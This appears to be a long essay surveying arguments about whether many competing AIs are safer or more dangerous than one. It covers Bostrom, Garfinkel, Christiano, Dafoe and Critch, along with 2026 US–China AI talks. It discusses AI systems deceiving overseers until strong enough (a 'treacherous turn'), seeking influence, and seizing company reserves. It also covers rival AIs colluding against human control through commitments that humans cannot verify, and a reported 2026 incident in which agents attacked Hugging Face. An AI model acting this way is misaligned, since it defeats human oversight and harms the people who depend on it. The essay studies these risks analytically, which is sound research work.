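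The same arithmetic can support the opposite conclusion. If each AI has a 90% chance of being aligned, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 is misaligned, compared with 10% for a single AI. Whether many AIs are safer therefore depends on whether a few aligned ones can protect people or a few misaligned ones can destroy them. Both calculations assume that each AI's alignment is independent of the others'. If every developer uses similar training methods, their systems may all fail in the same way, and having 20 would help much less.

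Some also argue that mistakes are easier to correct in a divided world. According to Millidge, if one AI dominates, alignment has to work perfectly the first time. If several AIs have similar strength, the others might restrain one that goes wrong, and developers could learn from the failure. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a 2025 post from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds research on advanced technologies, makes a similar case about institutions. It argues that a single organisation in charge of AI could make its own values permanent, attract ruthless people who want its power, and test its systems less thoroughly than many competing organisations would. Trying to create such an organisation could also be dangerous, since a rival with nuclear weapons might attack before the attempt succeeded. The post argues that people have underestimated the risks of having one power, but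 it doesn't claim to show that having many is better.

Humans might also be able to play AIs against one another. A reader of the post suggested that people too weak to control or defeat either of two superintelligent AIs might still decide a conflict between them by choosing a side. This could work if the two were almost equally strong, but human help would make little difference if one were ten times as strong as the other. The AI that people helped would also need some reason to treat them well after winning.

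### The case that many is more dangerous

The Foresight Institute's post also lists the risks of a divided world, beginning with the spread of dangerous technology. If advanced AI helps people design biological weapons or attack computer networks, each additional owner is another who might use it that way, and a balance of power among the others could not undo an irreversible attack. Suppose each owner has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe that ends civilisation. The chance of a catastrophe within a century is then about 10% with one owner and about 63% with ten. These numbers are illustrative, and an owner with no rivals might behave worse than one with nine.

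Better defences could reduce this danger. The post's example is seL4, a small program at the core of some operating systems. It lets each component use only the parts of the system it has permission to use, so an attacker who takes over one component doesn't automatically control the rest. Mathematical proofs show that this separation works. Wider use of such designs would make many networks harder to attack but wouldn't protect against an engineered disease.

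Bargaining between AIs could also fail even if each one is perfectly aligned with its owner. Jesse Clifton's Alignment Forum post *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (2020) concerns two sources of such failures, the selection of equilibria and the selection of priors. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy, and a bargaining problem usually has many. If two countries' AIs have to divide 100 units, a 50–50 split can be an equilibrium, and so can 70–30. One country's designer might teach its AI to demand 50 because the populations are equal, while the other's teaches its AI to demand 70 because its economy is larger. Each demand is reasonable, but they add up to 120, so there is no deal.

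A prior is what an agent believes before it gets new evidence. Suppose two AIs could fight over the 100 units, and a war would cost each of them 10. If both think the first has a 60% chance of winning, war is worth 50 to the first and 30 to the second, so many peaceful divisions would leave both better off. But if the first thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and the second thinks it has a 60% chance, they expect to get 60 and 50 from a war, and no division of 100 units can give both that much.

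Credible commitments can prevent some wars by letting the parties trust a peace agreement, but they can also make threats more effective. In another Alignment Forum post, *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, Anni Leskelä examined how AI systems might make such commitments. An AI that can prove it will keep a promise can prove in the same way that it will carry out a threat, even if doing so would hurt it. If its opponent has already committed to never giving in, both may suffer a disaster that neither wanted. More intelligence wouldn't necessarily help, since each side might have committed itself before learning what the other had done.

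### Would AIs check one another or join forces?

Rival AIs might also cooperate against humans. People can switch off, retrain, or replace AI systems, so two misaligned AIs with quite different goals would share an interest in ending human control. They could then divide what they gained. The post "A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans" makes the case for such an alliance. Millidge points out that *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, allows for a coalition between the leading American AI and its Chinese rival.

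Fearon's problem of trust applies to this alliance too. Once humans had lost control, the stronger AI could turn on the weaker one, so the weaker one might do better to report the plot. Humans can encourage this by rewarding AIs that report one another. But if AIs can make commitments that other AIs can verify and humans cannot, the weaker AI no longer has to worry about betrayal. The ability to make such commitments, which would help AIs avoid war with one another, would therefore also help them combine against people.

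Some evidence suggests that competing programs can learn to cooperate at other people's expense. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Without communicating, the programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the others punished it by cutting theirs for a while, then gradually returned to high prices. But the programs were far simpler than current AI systems, and they learned by playing the same game a very large number of times, whereas taking control from humans would be a single, risky attempt at something unfamiliar.

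METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face the month before. All the agents came from one developer, so the incident is weak evidence about whether rival developers' systems would join forces. It is stronger evidence of the risk in a company using its own agents to police one another. The reader who commented on the Foresight Institute's post thought that AIs of unrelated design would be less likely to collude, for example when two of them debate a question so that a human can judge who is right.

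### Treaty prospects in December 2026

Governments can already work towards a treaty. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks about AI's risks and benefits. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general.

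According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the emergency channel was still not operating in mid-November, and the two governments relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted a fund manager who asked whether the text would define an "incident" and who would be at each end of the line. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, also quoted there, doubted that either government would know how to reassure the other if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure by accident. A hotline makes it easier to say that an attack was unintended, but a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing.

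Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also carried an account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI "under human control". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement after the talks included the agreement on military decisions.

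These steps fall far short of the treaty Bostrom described. Neither government has announced a way to inspect the other's AI projects or an agency to enforce limits on them. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, was quoted in the Straits Times calling an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Bessent's more modest aims were to share methods of testing advanced models and to find ways for the two countries to warn each other about safety problems. Achieving these aims would make each government less likely to mistake an accident for an attack, but neither would have to give up any power.

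Meanwhile, the United States is drawing other countries into its own group. In November it signed a declaration with nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Kingdom, on protecting AI supply chains and preventing the theft or smuggling of sensitive technology. In response, China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive groupings. If the world settled into two blocs, fewer parties would have to agree to a global treaty, but in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model an attacker would also have only one rival to defeat.

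## 2014 to 2019: Why takeover by a single AI got more attention

*Superintelligence* gives one chapter to a world of many powers. The three chapters before it cover whether an intelligence explosion would end in doom by default, how people might control a superintelligence, and whether to build one that answers questions, obeys commands or acts on its own. Nearly all of this concerns a single superintelligence and the people who build it. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, also presents the book's central argument around a single superintelligence. The premises are that a "seed superintelligence" has the means to bring everything on Earth under its control, that its intelligence does not determine its goals, and that almost any goal gives it reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The conclusion is that existential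 catastrophe is a plausible default outcome.

Most early technical work on AI safety also dealt with one system at a time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, studied how an ideal reasoner should make decisions and keep its goals while modifying itself. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers from Google, OpenAI, Berkeley and Stanford, illustrated its problems with an imaginary cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to. Christiano worked on ways to train AI systems whose work people can't easily check.

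Some research did consider multiple AIs or competing developers. MIRI researchers also studied how programs that can read each other's code might cooperate. In a paper on openness in AI development, Bostrom warned that sharing source code and scientific results could make competition between developers tighter. But he was mainly worried that developers in a close race would have less time for safety before the takeoff, rather than about the world of competing powers that might follow it.

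Counting chapters and research projects exaggerates the imbalance, because alignment matters whether the world has one dominant AI or many. If ten companies each own a powerful AI, each still needs its AI to do what the company intends. The neglected subject was how competition would affect a world of many AIs and owners, even if every AI were aligned.

In *Superintelligence 17*, her reading group's notes on the chapter, Katja Grace wrote that the small space given to multipolar outcomes "probably doesn't reflect a broader consensus" that a singleton is more likely or more important. She listed the question of one superintelligence or many as a topic for further research, and noted that Bostrom had only briefly examined the time lags between large projects. One reader thought that many powers were unlikely unless somebody deliberately aimed for them, while another expected a world of many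 emulations if AI built from scratch proved difficult, but doubted that such a world would last long.

### What the assumption of a sudden jump supported

*A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) describes the case in *Superintelligence* as combining a focus on alignment, an assumption that AI capabilities would jump suddenly, and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe was likely. Tom Adamczewski wrote the essay in February 2019, while at the Governance of AI Programme in Oxford, and published it that May despite what he called significant flaws. He credited many of its ideas to his colleague Ben Garfinkel.

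He thought the jump supported three other claims. The first was that a single AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which requires a large gap between the best system and the next best. The second was that there would probably be a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough not to. If AI improves gradually instead, weaker systems should try to deceive people first and get caught. The third was that developers could not solve alignment by trial and error, because they could not recover from the first serious failure.

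Without the jump, each of these claims needs a new argument. One possible argument compares AIs with people instead of with each other. Even if a hundred AI systems are equally capable, together they may be so much more capable than humans that their goals determine the future. But anyone making this argument has to explain why people didn't correct the goals while the systems were still weak.

Adamczewski found that Christiano and Grace no longer relied on a jump in AI capabilities but still thought the danger came from misalignment. They seemed undecided about whether the resulting harm would count as an existential risk. Other writers worried about misuse of AI, war between great powers, or competition that erodes human values. Adamczewski thought these dangers were rarely existential in scale and had generally been argued for in less detail. Bostrom's 2004 paper is an exception on both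 counts, since it discusses the erosion of value at length and calls it a disaster.

Bostrom's argument also does not require a "jump". In his model of the takeoff, ability grows smoothly, but so quickly that a rival a few months behind cannot catch up. Smooth progress allows trial and error only if it is slow enough for people to notice a failure, understand it and change the next system. Adamczewski's criticism is therefore strongest against a takeoff that lasts for years, and much weaker if the same smooth progress takes a few weeks.

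### Garfinkel's case for smooth progress

Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, gave a fuller version of the criticism in an interview recorded around mid-2019. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours published it as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020).

Garfinkel first challenged a scenario he called "brain in a box", borrowing Yudkowsky's phrase. In it, AI has little effect on the world until, over a day or a month, somebody produces a system roughly as able as a person at almost everything. People had discussed at length what might happen after that point, but Garfinkel did not remember *Superintelligence* directly addressing how plausible the scenario was.

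He thought "smooth expansion" was more likely, with AI systems taking over more tasks each year and gradually becoming more general. By the time one of them could do everything a person can, others would already be better than people at most things. He also mentioned a proposal by his colleague Eric Drexler, in which specialised systems continue to do most of the work because they do it better than general ones.

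If progress is smooth, people have time to prepare and can use earlier AI systems to help check later ones. They should also see small failures before large ones. Garfinkel's example was a simulated robotic gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that it only seemed to be holding the object. He thought that if training tended to produce deceptive systems, some of the many systems in use would be caught. If 50 deceptive systems each had an independent 90% chance of escaping notice, the probability that all 50 would escape is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

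This is a good reason to expect warnings, but people also have to respond to them. They may understand a failure without knowing how to fix it, and a slightly unreliable system may still be profitable enough to use. Garfinkel said that people "presumably or hopefully" would not keep building systems that failed in alarming ways. In a multipolar world, a developer that stopped to investigate might lose business to one that didn't, so the competition that worried Bostrom could also weaken the restraint Garfinkel was relying on.

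Garfinkel put the chance of a very large jump below 10%, but stressed that this figure was somewhat made up. He compared the classic arguments to a mathematical proof with a doubtful assumption and some missing steps. The theorem might still be true, but the proof doesn't settle it. His estimate of the chance of an existential accident had fallen about tenfold. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, an online question-and-answer session, he put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe in the next century at 0.1% to 1%.

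### Whether takeover needs a jump

One reader at that session suggested that a single AI might take over without a large jump. If the world were already full of powerful specialised systems, the first general AI able to direct them might be much better at it than humans, and a lead of a few months might be enough. Garfinkel answered that people would probably automate the management of AI systems gradually too, but he was unsure how uneven progress would have to be for one group to get far ahead.

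Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, had already argued that takeover was possible during gradual progress. He guessed that several times in the industrial era, the strongest country could have beaten the whole world of 30 years earlier about 90% of the time, equivalent to a 400-point lead on the Elo scale used in chess. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. He expected a country or company to have trouble organising a coalition against a leading AI project, because AI research depends on small groups of talented people talking face to face. He later corrected his account of how leads shrink, which weakened this argument, but he still thought a decisive advantage was possible without a sudden jump in progress.

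As a second objection, the same reader asked whether several misaligned AIs seeking power at once would also be an existential risk, even if none gained an advantage over the others. Garfinkel agreed that they would. He said he wouldn't count on them to balance one another, any more than endangered gorillas should rely on wars between rival groups for protection. He thought smooth progress helped mainly by giving people warnings and chances to learn. He didn't see dividing power among many AIs as a major benefit in itself, because most of them would still have to be safe.

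Garfinkel was the best-known critic of the classic case for takeover, but he did not conclude that a world of many AIs would be safe. His criticism made such worlds seem more likely, though he largely did not examine their dangers.

### Possible reasons for the imbalance

Bostrom and others stated several beliefs that would justify concentrating on a single AI. It is harder to establish whether these beliefs determined what people worked on, and the evidence is mostly people's recollections.

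Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, which is a good reason to write mainly about one winner. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Garfinkel remembered that, a few years before 2020, those concerned with the long-term future had a strong feeling that human-level AI would probably arrive suddenly and soon. Some wondered whether students starting a doctorate in machine learning would finish too late.

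Another participant disagreed. He recalled that the main views of 2020, including Christiano's, were already visible in 2016, though none seemed particularly prominent then, and that by the summer of 2017 staff at leading organisations were saying that something else had replaced the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky model". He thought few people had changed their minds and that newcomers had brought different views. A third researcher's memories matched Garfinkel's. They all moved in the same small circle, so their disagreement shows that recollection is weak evidence.

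Belief in a fast takeoff can't be the whole explanation. If it were, people who gave up that belief should have turned their attention to competition among many powers. Garfinkel and his critic both thought that concerns about AI had become more diverse, but Christiano and Grace expected gradual progress and still concentrated on alignment.

The stakes of takeover are also easier to see. If an AI kills everyone, nobody has to argue about whether the loss is drastic or permanent. Under maxipok, this makes an enormous difference. If the future could hold 10^16 lives, Bostrom's most conservative estimate, then reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, is worth

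10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives,

which is a hundred times a million lives. Adamczewski's doubt about whether value erosion was existential in scale therefore had large consequences for anyone deciding what to work on.

Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes bad futures in which people survive, so maxipok as he wrote it does not favour preventing extinction over preventing value erosion. Readers may have applied it more narrowly. The Karlsruhe argument map, for instance, equates existential catastrophe with the extinction of human civilisation. When asked which of his views were least popular among effective altruists, Garfinkel included the view that improving the future is probably more important than preventing extinction, if both are equally tractable, though he wasn't sure how unpopular it was. These examples are suggestive, but they don't show that anybody avoided multipolar scenarios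 because they gave priority to preventing extinction.

Researchers could also turn the alignment of a single system into problems for a paper or an experiment. An engineer can build a small robot that exploits loopholes in its instructions and then try to fix it, but nobody can be confident that a small model of a world economy run by rival AIs will behave like the real one. The literature also drew people to work on a single AI. Lempel and colleagues report that many people Garfinkel knew became interested in AI risk through *Superintelligence* or Yudkowsky's essays, as he did himself, whereas the newer arguments often consisted of a few blog posts. Still, the single-AI problem was only "better defined" by comparison, since Garfinkel also complained that the classic arguments relied on vague notions such as "optimisation power" and "general intelligence".

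Bostrom also noted (p. 159) that a multipolar world is harder to predict than a singleton, because one has to know how its members will interact as well as their goals and abilities. Ten powers, for example, can form 1,013 different alliances of two or more members, and each power's best choice may depend on which of these it expects. This difficulty may have discouraged people from studying multipolar scenarios, though that is an inference, not Bostrom's claim. It probably deterred people trained in mathematics and computer science more than economists. Economists and political scientists have long studied interactions of this kind, and Bostrom's chapter borrows heavily from economics.

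He also wrote on that page that a competitive society of this kind might not last, and he believed that many powers would eventually unite into a singleton. Even if he was right, that is a weak reason to study only the singleton, because the period before it affects which singleton forms and what it values. If the powers compete for a century before they unite, competition may already have changed or eliminated the values Bostrom wanted to protect.

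A better defence of the low attention to multipolar scenarios is that little could be done about them. Garfinkel gave the example of the spread of farming in the Neolithic period. There is some evidence that people often preferred hunting and gathering, but a group that adopted farming gained an advantage over its neighbours, who then had to adopt it too or lose influence. The world was "anarchic", with many communities that could neither force one another to do things nor make credible promises, so no single group could have prevented the change, however well it understood what was happening. If AI arrives in a similarly divided world, a few researchers may have little influence over how it turns out, whereas if one AI or project will dominate, anyone who shapes its design could influence the whole future.

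This would justify spending less on steering a multipolar world, but it would not make such a world less dangerous. The farming example is close to Bostrom's argument for a singleton, in which a country that protects its hobbyists falls behind those that don't. Early farmers also had no writing, no treaties and no way of knowing what farming would lead to. Modern governments have writing, treaties and some ability to foresee consequences, and they have limited some dangerous technologies, though often incompletely. Finding out how much they could do would have required more research on multipolar scenarios than anyone had done by 2019.

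### After 2020

Research on interactions between AI systems has grown since then. In December 2020, Allan Dafoe and colleagues published *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which proposed studying how AI systems could understand one another, communicate, make commitments and build institutions. The Cooperative AI Foundation began work the following year with a $15 million philanthropic commitment. Its report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and colleagues (2025), distinguished three ways that groups of AI systems could fail: agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may fight, and agents meant to compete may collude. The report listed selection pressures, which Bostrom had worried about in 2002, among the factors that could make such failures more likely.

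The case for takeover also developed. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) set out to answer the objections critics had raised since the early work. It avoided the older language of AIs that maximise a "utility function", divided the argument into premises and gave a probability for each. This was much of the careful restatement that Adamczewski and Garfinkel had asked for, but it covered only misaligned AIs that seek power. A comparably full argument about competition and the gradual loss of human influence did not appear until 2025.

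Readers' interest in multipolar scenarios has been uneven. On the list of posts about them at LessWrong, a discussion site that shares many posts with the Alignment Forum, Critch's "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like" has a vote score of 285, while Akbir Khan's "Why multi-agent safety is important" has 10. Votes also depend on an author's reputation and writing, so the scores mainly show that posts about many AIs could find a large audience. The gap in attention between takeover by a single AI and multipolar scenarios has narrowed since 2014, but it is hard to say by how much, because alignment research is useful however many powers there are.

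In his 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers a different question, when people should launch superintelligence if only the interests of those already alive count. He says on his home page that its birth is "presumably not very far off". The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, was alarmed that the paper's calculations mostly favour an early launch, and in some cases an immediate one even if the chance of doom is as high as 95%.

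As a simplified example, suppose a person has 40 years left to live, and a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,000. A 5% chance of success is then worth 50 years on average, which is more than 40. Häggström objected that most people would refuse such a gamble, that many of them care about future generations, and that Bostrom said nothing about asking for their consent.

Bostrom explicitly left an analysis that includes future generations for later work. The slow erosion of value he warned about in 2004 would do much of its harm to people not yet born, so the calculation leaves out most of that harm.

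## 2018 to 2021: How control could be lost without a single takeover

Between 2018 and 2021, Paul Christiano, Allan Dafoe and Andrew Critch each described how gradual AI progress could end in permanent disaster, even if no single AI suddenly pulled ahead. Christiano blamed AI systems that don't do what their owners intend, while Dafoe and Critch put more of the blame on competition.

### Getting what you measure

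In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described a world that uses AI widely but hasn't solved alignment, rather than one in which a malicious AI surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage over humanity. He expected failure there to come in two parts, "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang".

Control could be lost gradually because trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but the same method can't be used to help Bob work out whether Alice would be good for the country, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning can search through a huge number of strategies, so it makes easily measured goals even easier to achieve relative to other goals. If a police force trains an AI to reduce reported crime, the AI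 may prevent crimes or discourage people from reporting them, since both improve its score.

Suppose ten insurance companies each put an AI in charge, and investors judge the companies by reported profit. At first profits rise because the AIs handle claims quickly and price risks well. When these improvements run out, the AIs find that customers who get a certain kind of letter don't appeal, and that a certain accounting method hides losses for years. The regulator bans the letter, and the AIs find another. Eventually the tricks are too complicated for people to spot, so the regulator buys its own AI and trains it to reduce complaints, which it can do by making it harder to complain.

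Having ten companies instead of one doesn't solve this. If an honest insurer reports a profit of $100 million and its rivals report $110 million, investors will move their money to the rivals. Competition usually protects customers who can tell good service from bad, but here the AIs are getting better at preventing them from telling the difference. Christiano similarly expected that some countries might "really put on the brakes" but would rapidly fall behind economically and militarily.

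He thought people might never agree on when things had gone wrong. They would be getting richer for a while, and the AIs' behaviour would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Shareholders would still legally own the companies, but their advisers would manipulate them into thinking their decisions mattered.

One reader thought people would solve this part by default, because they could use AI to improve their own reasoning. For example, an insurance customer could ask an AI adviser to check the company's letter. But this only helps if the adviser is trying to inform the customer, and an adviser trained on customer satisfaction would have the same flaw as the insurer.

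### Systems that seek influence

The bang involves AIs that try to expand their own influence, which includes control over money, machines, armed force and people's opinions. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well. A system that wanted influence and understood its situation would also score well, because systems that score well are the ones put to use.

Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. One reason to worry was that many goals lead to seeking influence, as Bostrom had argued, while few match what the developers intended. But training changes systems gradually, so they might be doing roughly the right thing before they are sophisticated enough to fake it.

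Two of the ten insurers' AIs might then report identical profits, although one is trying to serve the company and the other is trying to control as much money as it can. Investors couldn't tell them apart, so they would give both more capital. If investors tested for trustworthiness, they would reward whatever looked trustworthy, and an influence-seeking system has a strong incentive to look that way.

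Such a system gains by behaving well as long as people can recover from its misbehaviour. This changes once the economy depends on so many automated systems that it could not recover if they failed together. Christiano expected the catastrophe to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. If a cyberattack froze payments, for example, one insurer's AI might move the company's reserves out of its owners' reach. Hospitals would go unpaid, the AIs running other firms would face conditions they had never met in training, and some of them would start to fail or seize what they could.

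The danger depends on whether the failures are linked. If each of the ten insurers has a 5% chance of failing in a given year and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is about one in ten trillion. If the same shock would bring down all of them, the chance is 5%. Christiano distinguished this kind of collapse from an ordinary crisis because people would afterwards face powerful systems that they probably couldn't get rid of. Control could also be lost quietly, with military leaders giving an order one day and finding that their automated forces ignored it.

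A reader objected that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose, so they should police one another. Every world leader could launch a coup tomorrow, but this doesn't make a wave of coups likely. Another reader replied that many Chinese commanders became warlords around the same time in the early twentieth century, and that AIs might act if they expected people to take their influence back. The first reader thought coordination would be difficult for AIs as powerful as today's companies and fairly easy for AIs as powerful as countries. But AIs might not need to coordinate much, just as depositors in a bank run withdraw their money because others are doing so, without any plan.

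### Whether Christiano and Grace called this existential

Christiano wrote of an "unrecoverable catastrophe" but did not use the word "existential" in the post. The bang fits Bostrom's definition, since people permanently lose control to systems with other aims. The whimper is harder to classify. It is permanent in Christiano's description, because people end up without any real ability to influence where society is going. But he allowed that people could legitimately argue about whether the AIs' purposes were much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials, so the loss might not be drastic. Adamczewski thought that Christiano and Katja Grace were undecided on this point.

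Christiano was clearer in his replies to readers. One reader complained that the post implied no robot armies would seize control, and that the news site Vox had read it that way. Christiano agreed that the whimper was misleading in this sense. He expected a robot takeover shortly afterwards, perhaps within about a year, and had focused on the earlier period because it was people's last chance to prevent the disaster. He also said his median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

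For Christiano, the whimper was mostly a stage on the way to AIs taking over. Other researchers later argued that it could be permanent only if AIs took over, because people can rebuild lost skills and repeal bad rules unless something actively stops them. Donald Hobson, commenting on Clarke's *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020), thought that most easily measured goals would end in disaster if AIs pursued them hard enough. He saw no sharp line between an AI that cuts crime through education and one that cuts it by rewiring people's brains. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said the most likely risk was in a world where very few people understood the most important domains.

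*Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) describes a businessman, Bob, who uses an AI to plan his strategy. The AI gives Bob a thriving business and gradually gets the future for itself, at the expense of distant resources that Bob neither owns nor cares about. Bob knowingly accepts this trade, so neither "misuse" nor "misalignment" alone covers both his part and the AI's. Grace called the scenario "a natural way for the future to be destroyed in an economy" on the AI Impacts website, which would be an existential loss. A reader replied that an AI aligned with Bob would ultimately hand its resources back to him, so the scenario only works if the AI would keep them.

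Grace was more explicit in 2024, when she and Nathan Young published an AI Impacts list of arguments that AI poses an existential risk. The list included competition that produces outcomes nobody wants, along with the counterargument that AI might not make such competition worse overall.

### Harm without an accident or a villain

Allan Dafoe, then director of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, thought that people focused too narrowly on misuse of AI and accidents caused by developers, which a particular person could have prevented by being kinder, more careful or more competent. He and his colleague Remco Zwetsloot added structural risk, which comes from the incentives and relationships around a technology. In a 2020 essay, Dafoe gave the example of the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, fast-moving offensive warfare, strategic bombing and climate change. It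 is hard to blame any one person or company for these.

Competition can create structural risk by making caution expensive. Suppose two laboratories compete for a prize worth 100. If both test their systems thoroughly, or neither does, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one skips the tests, its chance rises to 90%. Skipping exposes a laboratory to accidents and lawsuits that cost it 20 on average. Their expected gains are then:

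| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | 50 | 10 |
| Laboratory skips | 70 | 30 |

Each laboratory does better by skipping, whatever its rival does, so both skip, and each expects 30 when it could have had 50. If skipping cost a laboratory more than 40, neither would do it. A laboratory so far ahead that skipping raised its chances of winning only from 95% to 97% would also have no reason to skip. Dafoe made the general point that the pressure depends on how much extra effort improves the chance of winning, so it can be strongest when competitors are closely matched.

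The table does not include people outside the race. If an accident would also harm them, the laboratories may skip tests even when the total harm is enormous, because most of it would fall on others.

Dafoe extended the argument from safety to anything people value. If privacy, equality or leisure makes a company or country slightly less competitive, its leaders have a reason to sacrifice some of it. He called this value erosion, and traced it to Bostrom's 2004 paper. He thought that in the long run, competition could favour companies, countries or autonomous AIs that make bad values permanent. He listed value erosion among possible existential risks and existential risk factors, which make other catastrophes more likely, without saying which it was.

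A reader objected that competition often improves safety, because parents pay extra for safe baby products and car makers advertise crash protection. When Ford offered seat belts and a padded dashboard for $27, only 2% of buyers took them, so a car maker that left them out was giving customers what they wanted. The reader accepted Dafoe's conclusion about AI, but attributed it to the harm unsafe AI could do to third parties. Dafoe replied that he meant the kinds of safety that don't help a company win, and that competitors may accept more danger even when only they are at risk.

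AI could also weaken some races. Grace, Young and Hart (2024) pointed out in *Argument for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* that competitors race partly because they don't know who will win. With better information from AI, a laboratory that was hopelessly behind might stop cutting corners.

### Critch's production web

Dafoe described a kind of risk but did not work through a complete disaster. Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, worked through several in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In each, humanity dies out, and no single person, company or AI is the cause.

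The main story begins when researchers publish a method that combines language processing with planning. Competing companies use it to build management assistants, and managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind.

Highly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities then start trading mainly with one another, because they negotiate faster than companies run by people. Manufacturers with robots that can build almost anything join them, forming a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. One of them builds an engineering assistant that improves the management assistant, and within a few years software and robots replace nearly all the remaining staff, who leave with generous retirement packages.

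The companies sell people many goods at very low prices. They also replace banks, which are too slow for them, with trade in digital currencies, so regulators lose the records they would need to find out what is going on. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Nobody can bring a case against the companies because consumers are better off, which is the test under competition law.

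By the time people agree that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and supply everyone's basic needs. The companies no longer need to please people, and they gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can't survive.

Critch then retold the story with different actors but the same ending. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies and the others have to follow or fall behind. In a faster version, automated organisations that trade in a digital currency cover the Earth with factories in about two years.

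Critch called this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result no matter who carries out each step. His example was a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. In the production web, competition keeps the process going. If regulators shut down one company, another takes its customers. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert), who helped Critch with the concept, explained that a market's structure, such as whether it has monopolies or unions, can account for such outcomes better than the choices of particular firms. Critch concluded that aligning or shutting down individual AIs would not be enough, and that people also needed to reduce competitive pressure and build more cooperative institutions.

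The variations support part of this. Competition would plausibly lead companies to automate management whether or not they automated engineering first. But every version assumes that the countries or companies that resist are too weak or too few to change the outcome. Replacing one firm with another doesn't test that assumption. A version in which the largest powers agreed on a limit would test it, but Critch didn't write one.

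### Would well-aligned AIs stop the race?

Christiano and others challenged the story in the comments, asking why companies run by AIs that were aligned with their shareholders would let the shareholders die. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, thought the management assistants were plainly misaligned with their own users. Christiano agreed that aligned companies would also automate, trade quickly and reinvest nearly everything, but said their owners could still decide what to do with the proceeds. He asked why an aligned AI chief executive wouldn't explain the situation to its board, and why it would put less effort into securing food and oxygen than electricity for factories.

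Christiano also thought that caring about people would cost very little in competition. He compared an average owner who saves 99% of income with one who saves 95% and spends the rest on things people value, and estimated that the second owner's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the loss is smaller. The second owner's wealth grows

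10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900-fold,

so the owner keeps about 69% of the original share. Taxes and wars would normally move far more wealth than this.

Carl Shulman argued that a few governments could stop the process. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion of a world output of more than $130 trillion, and China produced more than $14 trillion. These powers already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Honest AI advisers would tell leaders that everyone, including themselves, was going to die, and leaders would then have the same motive to cooperate as they have to avoid nuclear war. He added that this could change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them.

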